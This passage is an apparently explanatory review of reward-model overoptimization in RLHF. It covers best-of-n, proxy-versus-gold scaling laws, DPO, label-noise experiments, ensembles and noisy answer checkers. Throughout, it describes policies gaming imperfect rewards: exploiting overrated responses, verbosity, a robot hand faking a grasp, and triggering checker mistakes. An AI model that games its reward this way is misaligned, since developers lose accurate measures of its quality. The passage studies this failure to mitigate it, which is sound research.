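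They designed a method called InferenceTimePessimism that achieves this rate. It gives each response a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, or zero if it scores below. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A very high score makes a response more likely to be chosen but, unlike in best-of-n, does not ensure it. For a fixed setting of the method, drawing more responses never weakens its guarantee.

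The same weighting shows how little correlation a guarantee needs if optimization is gentle enough. Suppose the cutoff lies below every score, so that each response's probability is multiplied by an amount proportional to its score minus the cutoff. Average quality then rises by exactly

Cov(score, quality) / (average score − cutoff),

which is positive for any positive correlation, however the errors are arranged. With the cutoff three standard deviations below the average score, the gain is r/3 standard deviations of quality. That is 0.30 when r is 0.9 and 0.07 when r is 0.2 (own calculations). Best-of-2 works in nearly the same way, because its weights rise in a straight line with a response's rank, and this is why it needs a correlation of only 0.21.

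Huang and colleagues compared their method with best-of-8,192 on three sets of mathematics and science questions, using four reward models and answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. If scores were normally distributed, guaranteeing improvement at n = 8,192 would take a correlation of about 0.998 (own calculation). But best-of-8,192 beat the starting policy's accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of question set and reward model, by up to 42%. Both exceptions involved the smallest reward model, and only one was a drop clearly larger than the margin of error. In that case, on grade-school mathematics, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while Huang and colleagues' method raised it by 0.9%.

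The new method did better than best-of-n in 8 of the 12 combinations, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers used its best setting but did not tune n. With the two larger reward models on grade-school mathematics, best-of-8,192 did about as well as the new method or slightly better.

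## How far can a reward model be optimized before true quality falls?

In most experiments, true quality rises, levels off and then falls as researchers optimize a policy harder. How far the rise continues depends mainly on the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons it learned from. Most of these experiments use a larger reward model in place of human judges. The few tests with human judges found the same rise and fall, but suggest that such substitutes often miss or underestimate the decline.

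### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

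Two formulas fitted the results. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score over the starting policy is

best-of-n: gain = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d·(α − β·log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this β is not the strength of a KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when tested up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

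The peaks follow from setting each slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·d.

One of the paper's captions gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

The table shows a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration. Gains are in standard deviations of the gold score (own calculations).

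| n | KL (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad, with any n from about 17 to 2,800 achieving at least 90% of the maximum gain. Best-of-n becomes worse than the starting policy only when n exceeds about 24 million. In general, optimizing to twice the best KL loses 17% of the peak gain for best-of-n and 8% for reinforcement learning, while stopping at half the best KL loses 9% and 5%, respectively (own calculations).

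But overshooting is easier in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Increasing KL from 4 to 8 nats with best-of-n requires going from 147 samples to about 8,100. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling KL would take only about 40% more steps (own calculation).

If errors were normal and independent of quality, the gain from best-of-n would be √reliability × M(n), where M(n) is close to 1.3 times d for any n from 4 to 1,000. The curve would be almost a straight line, with α at about 1.3 × √reliability and β near zero (own calculation). A clearly positive β therefore suggests a different kind of error, such as the extremal effects that Gao and colleagues say cause the decline.

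### What moves the peak

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and larger proxies allowed a higher gold score. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same across proxy sizes, so the differences came from β. Small changes in β move the peak a lot because its position depends exponentially on β. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 (own calculation).

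More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them hardly improved the gold score. Proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score after optimization. Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and produced substantially better policies.

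Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This suggests that a larger policy doesn't exploit a given reward model sooner, though they tested only two sizes, both small by current standards.

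Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without one, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that any penalty was far better than none. The two results are consistent because the second study compared policies at the end of training, when the unpenalized ones had gone far past the peak.

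*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from size in reward models that generate their verdicts as text. Larger ones produced better policies, even when the reward model was already bigger than the policy. Reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on test sets than those that answered directly, but policies trained against them were usually worse. Some partly trained reward models also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

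### Quality falls even when every label is correct

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization even with noise-free labels, so label noise cannot be its whole cause. The same gold model provided both the labels and the final evaluation, so the labels had no shared error either. In the terms used earlier, the labels were perfectly reliable and valid.

The errors arose when small proxy reward models were trained on comparisons that did not cover most possible responses. More careful labelers would not fix this, although wrong labels can add to the errors.

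### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the fact that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty has a known form. Its probability for a response is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β), where β is now the penalty strength. Solving for the reward gives

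r(response) = β · log[π(response) / π₀(response)] + a constant for the prompt.

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the constant and leaves only the policy's own probabilities. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO leads to overoptimization even though it never searches for responses that a reward model overrates. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

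Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but win rates still fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their other formula, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about equally well, so neither formula was clearly better.

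Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the labels constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B fits these labels as well as one that gives almost all of it to C, which nobody has judged. In real datasets, nearly all possible responses are unjudged, like C. In a small simulation with a single preference label, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, while the sequences in the data became less likely.

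This is the same lack of coverage that hurt the proxies, but here it affects the policy directly. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the reward implied by each policy had no visible relationship with the win rate.

### How much optimization can M comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one: with M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

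√min(log M, KL).

Their model treats the true quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the policy has to choose among the relevant ones. It knows only the M labels, which someone collected without knowing the prompt. The exact upper bound is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

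It combines two limits, and the smaller one applies.

The KL budget sets the first limit. Raising the mean of a normally distributed quantity by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats of KL divergence, and shifting the whole distribution achieves this minimum. A budget of KL nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2·KL) standard deviations, however good the data are. The proof shows that the gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, where σ is the standard deviation. Minimizing this bound over t gives the limit.

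The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. Even if the exact quality of every compared response were available, a policy could do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant ones. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ·√(2 log N), and setting N = 2pM gives the second half of the bound.

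Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound when M and KL are large. The M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives their complete ranking, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked relevant one.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with log M, because a smaller budget wastes information in the labels and a larger one cannot increase the achievable gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to M. The gain from extra labels is small, though. If every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the upper bound by only 21% (own calculations). The rule also doesn't give the right budget for a particular dataset, because that depends on p, which describes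 how well labels carry over between prompts and is hard to measure.

The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. The proxy in its proofs scores each response at its expected quality given the labels, so a response nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimizing harder against such a proxy may not improve quality, but it never lowers it. A trained reward model instead extrapolates to unfamiliar responses and sometimes gives them very high scores.

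To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they found the n that gave the highest gold score and recorded the gain at that peak.

For the smallest proxy, straight lines in √log M and log M explained 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation in peak gain. √log M and log M correlate at about 0.999 over this range (own calculation), so it is hard to tell from this fit which one describes the gain better. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so returns clearly diminish fast. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than log M, though the margin was small.

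The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The number of training updates also rose with dataset size, from one to 500. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts or longer training.

### When a third of the labels are wrong

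The same study includes runs with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. The researchers drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always preferring the response with the higher gold score. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, making them noisier than typical human data, in which 17% to 28% of labels are wrong by the earlier estimates. Two independent labelers with a 33.6% error rate would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs (own calculation).

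The √log M curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation in peak gain, and log M fitted about as well. This is good evidence that optimization against very noisy labels can keep improving as the dataset grows. The noise may still have reduced the gain at every M, because a lower curve can have the same shape. The noise was also of a mild kind, because Bradley–Terry errors are independent and fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, so they average out.

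In the theory, labelers' mistakes average out because each response appears in many comparisons, so its share of wins becomes a reliable score. In the experiment, each response appeared in only one comparison, so the proxy reward models must have averaged over similar responses. That would not work if labelers made the same mistake on all of them.

Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy. Besides best-of-n, they tried reweighting the sampled responses to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, and got almost identical results. But reweighting is limited to responses the starting policy has already produced, and a trained policy can produce others.

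### When people judge the result

Two years before the gold-model experiments, Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to measure how optimizing against a reward model affects summary quality. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties, including one that reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the initial policy. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse while the reward model predicted further improvement.

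They also tested best-of-n up to n = 2,048, using several reward models and ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. When they selected by ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. A weak proxy can lose its accuracy as the policy improves. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the original model but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from the model trained on human feedback.

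*AlpacaFarm* repeated the test on general instructions, using crowd workers to label the training data and judge the results. Win rates rose and then fell for reinforcement learning, best-of-n and a method that trains on best-of-n outputs. When AI judges replaced the crowd workers, a pool of 13 varied judges, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random, reproduced the decline. A single GPT-4 judge did not, although it agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did. With GPT-4 as both labeler and judge, best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, but people preferred reinforcement learning's outputs.

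*AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent human labels cause part of the strong overoptimization. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results, where quality declined even with perfectly consistent labels. Most likely, consistent labels delay the peak in quality but don't remove it. *AlpacaFarm*'s reward models started from a 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of Gao and colleagues' largest proxy, so their peak may have been beyond the range tested.

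### How well do gold models stand in for people?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Gold models seem to reproduce the overall pattern seen with people. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning reach similar gold scores at the same proxy score, even though reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges. AI judges can also rank training methods well. In *AlpacaFarm*, the ranking from simulated labelers and judges correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from people.

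Simulated judges are less reliable at measuring how much a particular policy has improved. According to *AlpacaFarm*'s simulated judges, reinforcement learning on the noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged the outputs, a policy trained this way won 43% of the time, while the starting model won 44%. A policy trained on labels from the single GPT-4 judge won 50%, and one trained on human labels won 55%.

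*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) found a similar failure. People and an AI judge ranked seven models in largely the same order, except for one trained against a general reward model. That model's long-winded answers lowered its human scores. Stand-ins for human judgment may be least accurate for the heavily optimized policies that researchers use them to study.

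Using a different model to judge the result doesn't fully solve this. Machine translation researchers often use a form of best-of-n, sampling many translations and keeping the one that a learned quality metric rates best. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) chose among 128 translations of each passage. Selecting with one metric, MetricX, cut MetricX's own error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and raised the score from XCOMET-XXL, a separate learned metric, from 82.3 to 85.5.

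Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Overall, they found translations chosen by a single metric no better than the model's ordinary output. The learned metrics had apparently overrated many of the same translations. When Kovacs and colleagues selected translations by average rank across several metrics, the raters found them significantly better than the ordinary output. Comparing against the ordinary output doesn't show that selecting harder lowered quality, because that output was generated by a different method, which may produce better translations than a typical random sample.

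Other translation studies reached different results. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), people gave significantly higher ratings to translations chosen with a learned metric. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), one selection method beat the baseline in every test on a metric related to the one used for selection, but it produced markedly worse translations. Selecting translations with a learned metric can improve quality, but a higher score on a related metric is weak evidence of improvement.

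When several judges do report a decline, it is more convincing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model to hold clinical counseling conversations, using only a reward model's score as the reward. Three AI judges scored the same conversations, and all three scores fell from the peak to the end of training: from 3.69 to 3.37 for GLM 5.2, from 3.85 to 3.54 for Kimi K3, and from 3.90 to 3.36 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Errors that judges share usually favor an overoptimized policy, so they are unlikely to explain a decline in all three scores.

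Gold-model experiments probably overestimate how far a given proxy can be optimized before true quality peaks. The gold model and the proxy often have similar architectures and training, so they may overrate some of the same responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that gold models also score responses more consistently than people do. And because the gold score is true quality by definition, these experiments leave out every error that human labelers share. Gao and colleagues call this a second source of overoptimization and give the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. But their proxies were tiny by current standards, and larger reward models peak later. Their curves are therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for the KL at which a current system would begin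 to decline.

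## What happens when preference labels are corrupted on purpose?

Training on preference labels usually still improves a model when researchers flip up to 45% of the labels at random, but the model improves less. Heavy optimization makes the damage worse. In experiments where true quality hardly declined with clean labels, it peaked and then fell when researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

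Nobody knows which labels in human data are wrong. But if a researcher takes labels from a gold reward model and corrupts a chosen share of them, they know exactly how many are wrong and can vary that share while keeping everything else the same.

### Why a reward model can be more accurate than its labels

Suppose a labeler would choose response A with probability p, and someone then flips each label with probability η, whatever the responses are like. The recorded label favours A with probability

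p′ = (1 − η)·p + η·(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2η)·(p − ½).

Flipping a fraction η of labels at random shrinks every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2η. With 25% flips, a 90% preference becomes 70%, and with 45% flips it becomes 54%. The preference stays above 50% as long as η is below one half, so a reward model can still recover the right order by pooling many labels. If 45% of labels are wrong, the majority of 100 labels is right 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 is right 99.9% of the time (own calculations).

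The random variation in an average of N labels shrinks with √N. Making up for a signal that is only 1 − 2η as strong therefore takes about

1 / (1 − 2η)²

times as many labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive the same dependence for methods such as DPO, assuming a limited number of training steps. In their theory, the number of labels needed also rises when the model's internal representations separate the two kinds of example poorly. Their tests on Llama models agreed: accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the better-separated of two datasets.

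The formula assumes flips are equally likely on every pair. In the normal model from earlier, wrong labels fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where they do less harm, and the multiplier is only 1/cos²(πη). The table compares the two cases (own calculations, assuming quality is a linear function of the responses' features).

| Wrong labels | Labels needed, random flips | Labels needed, errors mostly on close pairs |
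|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 10 times |
| 45% | 100 times | 41 times |

Knowing the flip rate doesn't remove this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels from the usual loss and divides the result by 1 − 2η, where η is the flip rate. The division restores the signal to full strength but magnifies its random variation, by a factor of ten when the flip rate is 45%.

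### When pooling labels fails

Pooling labels from several raters doesn't remove errors they share, such as a preference for longer answers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) simulated a similar bias by flipping labels based on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Across flip rates of 10% to 40%, standard training learned a direction that was on average 34 degrees away from the correct one. The error was 22 degrees with random flips and 9 degrees with correct labels. The best of six methods for handling wrong labels reduced the 34-degree error only to 32 degrees.

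Pooling also needs enough labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a threshold of about 2,000 correct labels. If the formula applied to that threshold, it would rise to 8,000 with 25% of labels flipped and 200,000 with 45% flipped (own calculation).

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels instead of averaging them out. The standard loss encourages this. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss puts the most weight on pairs where the model contradicts the label. If a reward model correctly favours one response by a gap of 3, the loss gradient with respect to that gap is 20 times as large for a flipped label as for a correct one (own calculation). Once the model has fitted the flipped label, it will overrate the same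 response every time, and probably similar ones too, so a policy can learn to exploit the error.

### Flipping up to half of the labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested noise rates from 5% to 50% on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter policy. The researchers corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

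- **Random noise:** they flipped each label with a fixed probability.
- **Stochastic noise:** they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so that close pairs had more wrong labels.
- **Gaussian noise:** they added a normally distributed error to each gold score and preferred the response with the higher total.

They then trained the policy with DPO and measured how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's. The win rate stayed above 50% even when 45% of the labels were wrong. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 50% noise, where the labels contain no information, the trained policy was worse than the starting one.

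The shrinking signal can explain why the decline speeds up. Suppose that with clean labels, the evidence for the right direction is four times its standard error. Flipping a fraction η of the labels reduces that ratio to about 4(1 − 2η). The chance of learning the right direction is still 95% when 30% of labels are flipped, but falls to 79% at 40% and 50% at 50% (own calculation).

At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is slightly surprising, because wrong labels on close pairs should matter less. The result is weak evidence that only the noise rate matters, since all three kinds average out over many labels and none imitates a bias that raters share.

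Stronger KL regularization, which keeps a policy closer to its starting point, did not help, and on summaries it sometimes made results worse. It limits how much the policy learns from correct labels as well as wrong ones. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful.

Removing close pairs worked better for stochastic and Gaussian noise. Keeping only pairs where the gold scores implied at least 80% confidence in the better response improved results consistently, even though it discarded more than half of the data. This filter could not help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A developer would also have to estimate the confidence without a gold model.

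Gao, Alon and Metzler put the noise in real preference data at 20–40%, a figure that later papers often repeat. Their range for human labels, 19–37%, matches how often people disagreed with each other on MT-Bench (19% excluding ties, 37% including them), so it overstates how many labels are wrong.

### Do ensembles help?

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models protects against label noise, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. By the formula, such a dataset is worth about 11,500 clean labels (own calculation). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then compared using one model alone with three ways of combining all five:

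- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to λ times the variance of the scores

Suppose four models correctly score a poor response at 0 and the fifth scores it at 10. The average is 2, so the response still gains from the mistake, while the lowest score is 0. The variance is 16, so with λ at 0.5 the penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 16, or −6 (own calculation).

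The researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 25% noise, best-of-n overoptimized against single reward models and against their average score, but not against the lowest score or the penalized average. With clean labels, overoptimization was difficult to observe in this range. Noise therefore seems to make overoptimization start earlier, as expected if it effectively shrinks the dataset. The *AlpacaFarm* experiments had suggested the same.

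Averaging the five reward models fails because it reduces an error in one model to a fifth but doesn't remove it, so a policy can still exploit it. During reinforcement learning on noisy labels, the variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the average, but only by about 20% with the disagreement penalty. Coste and colleagues interpret the larger increase as a sign that the policy was exploiting individual models that overrated its responses.

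Averaging reward models was still much better than using one. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the gold model scored the average's best-of-12,500 choice above a single model's choice in 72.3% of comparisons. The penalized average did only slightly better, at 73.8%. The difference between the two averages was larger in reinforcement learning, where the plain average won 56.2% of comparisons and the penalized average won 63.1%.

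In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. As in the DPO results, a strong penalty can prevent a decline without producing a better policy. Ensembles also kept their advantage with 35% of labels flipped.

An ensemble can catch an error only if its members disagree. If all five models learned the same bias from the labels, even the lowest score would be too high.

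### What newer models show

Both studies used small models. Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a policy with 770 million parameters. Coste and colleagues trained one with 1.4 billion, using reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In newer experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, still small by 2026 standards, robustness varied widely.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on human preference data after flipping another 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. Their corrected loss greatly reduces a label's influence on training when the reward model strongly favors the other response. GPT-5 then compared the response that the reward model scored highest out of 20 with the starting model's default response. The table gives the win rates.

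| Model and task | Standard loss, no added flips | Standard loss, 20% | Standard loss, 40% | Corrected loss, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

The true noise rates were higher than those in the column headings. The dialogue data came from Anthropic, whose workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If 28% of those labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of them at random would raise the share of wrong labels to about 46% (own calculation). Llama still won almost 70% of comparisons at that level, while Qwen lost more often than it won.

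Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. On another dataset with no added flips, the standard loss gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 68.9% and Qwen-3-8B 54.3%. The corrected loss raised these to 72.5% and 64.6%.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 preference comparisons. When they flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels, the resulting policies won 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% of head-to-head comparisons against a policy trained on the original labels. They then gave each label a weight that falls when the policy confidently contradicts it. The win rates rose to 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1%, so these policies did better than ordinary DPO on the original labels.

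Finding the wrong labels can't fully explain the method's success. At most half of the labels it marked down were flipped. A rival method, PLC-DPO, won equally often, although it adjusted flipped and correct labels at the same rate. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, perhaps because the original labels contained errors or because the methods improve training in other ways.

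### Giving reliable raters more weight

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate how accurate each rater is. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this while training the policy. Let p be the policy's current probability that the chosen response is better, and a the estimated share of the rater's labels that are correct. The probability that this label is correct is then

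w = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − a)).

Training gives the label a weight of w and the opposite label a weight of 1 − w. The rater's estimated accuracy then moves towards the average w of their labels, and the process repeats. If the policy gives the chosen response a 20% chance of being better, w is 0.69 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.27 for one who is right 60% of the time (own calculation). Training therefore gives more weight to the opposite of the second rater's label than to the label itself.

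Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, with 227 raters. They measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The win rate rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with the method for Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

The paper's headline gain of 7.0 points comes from a different dataset, which doesn't identify raters, so the method treated all labels as the work of one person. That gain must therefore come from weighting individual labels rather than from estimating each rater's reliability. Without a run on MultiPref that also treats all labels as one person's, it isn't clear how much the rater estimates contributed there. The 7.0-point gain also depended on tuning, and fell to between 1.6 and 4.9 points with other settings of two parameters.

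The method judges raters by how well they agree with the policy, which learns from all the raters. If the policy starts out badly wrong, the method may treat wrong labels as reliable, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. It will also rate people with unusual but stable tastes as inaccurate and people who share the majority's bias as accurate. The same concern applies to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, which estimates raters' reliability and prioritizes labels with high consensus.

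### Does training on noisy labels help at all?

Optimizing against deliberately corrupted labels usually still helps, provided that the errors are independent and there are enough labels. Policies trained with DPO beat their starting policy at 45% noise in Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments, and in all four of Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests with 40% added flips. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain kept growing with the size of the dataset even when a third of the labels were wrong.

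The clearest exception is Qwen's 43.9% on dialogue, which shows that a developer can't assume a benefit when nearly half of the labels are wrong. The reward model may not have chosen worse than chance, because its choices were compared with the model's default response, which may be better than a random one of the 20. Typical human data has about 20% wrong labels, and at that rate independent errors alone are unlikely to make training useless.

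### Does training on them for longer help?

More training on the same noisy labels can help at first. In Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu's experiments, after one pass through the data, policies trained on noisy labels with standard methods won about 30% of comparisons against a DPO policy trained on clean labels. After two passes, they won between 37% and 45% on average. The harm from memorizing flipped labels had therefore not yet outweighed the benefit of more training. This may not hold elsewhere, since the DPO models that Rafailov and colleagues trained on summaries often peaked after a quarter of one pass, even with no labels deliberately flipped.

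Optimizing a policy for longer against a reward model trained on noisy labels is riskier. With a single reward model and a weak KL penalty, true quality eventually fell. When Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with the cautious ensembles and a small KL penalty, true quality stayed close to its best level, but the extra steps improved it little.

If label errors are independent, collecting more labels works better than training longer on the existing labels. Errors in the new labels are unrelated to the earlier ones and partly cancel them, while another pass over the same data repeats the same errors.

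## How much error can reinforcement learning tolerate when the right answer is known?

On mathematics and programming tasks, random mistakes in the reward mostly slow reinforcement learning down, as long as correct answers still earn rewards more often than wrong ones. One model learned almost normally when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, though another collapsed at 30%. Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous, and can ruin training even if they are rare at first.

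Tasks with known answers allow the clearest test for a threshold because a program can check true quality by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running the policy's code on tests. Researchers can corrupt an exact share of the rewards during training, then grade the finished policy with a checker they trust. The policy trains directly on the corrupted rewards, so mistakes by a reward model don't complicate the result.

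Ordinary checkers also make mistakes. In an October 2026 review of 58 studies of such mistakes, Gupta and Joshi give figures for MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### Why learning reverses at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce a checker's errors to one number:

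J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

J is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (TPR) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (FPR). A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. The rule-based checker above has a J of 0.90, and the AI judge has a J of 0.50 (own calculation).

Their analysis covers GRPO, a common training method in which the policy answers each question several times and each reward counts only relative to the group's average. If a share p of the answers are wrong, the average reward is (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR. Subtracting it from the expected reward for each kind of answer gives

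correct answer: TPR − average = p·J

wrong answer: FPR − average = −(1 − p)·J.

GRPO divides these differences by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, and then makes the answers with positive results more probable. On average, training favours the correct answers if J is above 0, the wrong answers if J is below 0, and neither if J is 0.

The share of wrong answers changes at a rate proportional to

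−(J/σ) · p² · (1 − p)².

The update to the log-odds of a wrong answer is proportional to p(1 − p), and converting that update into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again. Learning is therefore slow on questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

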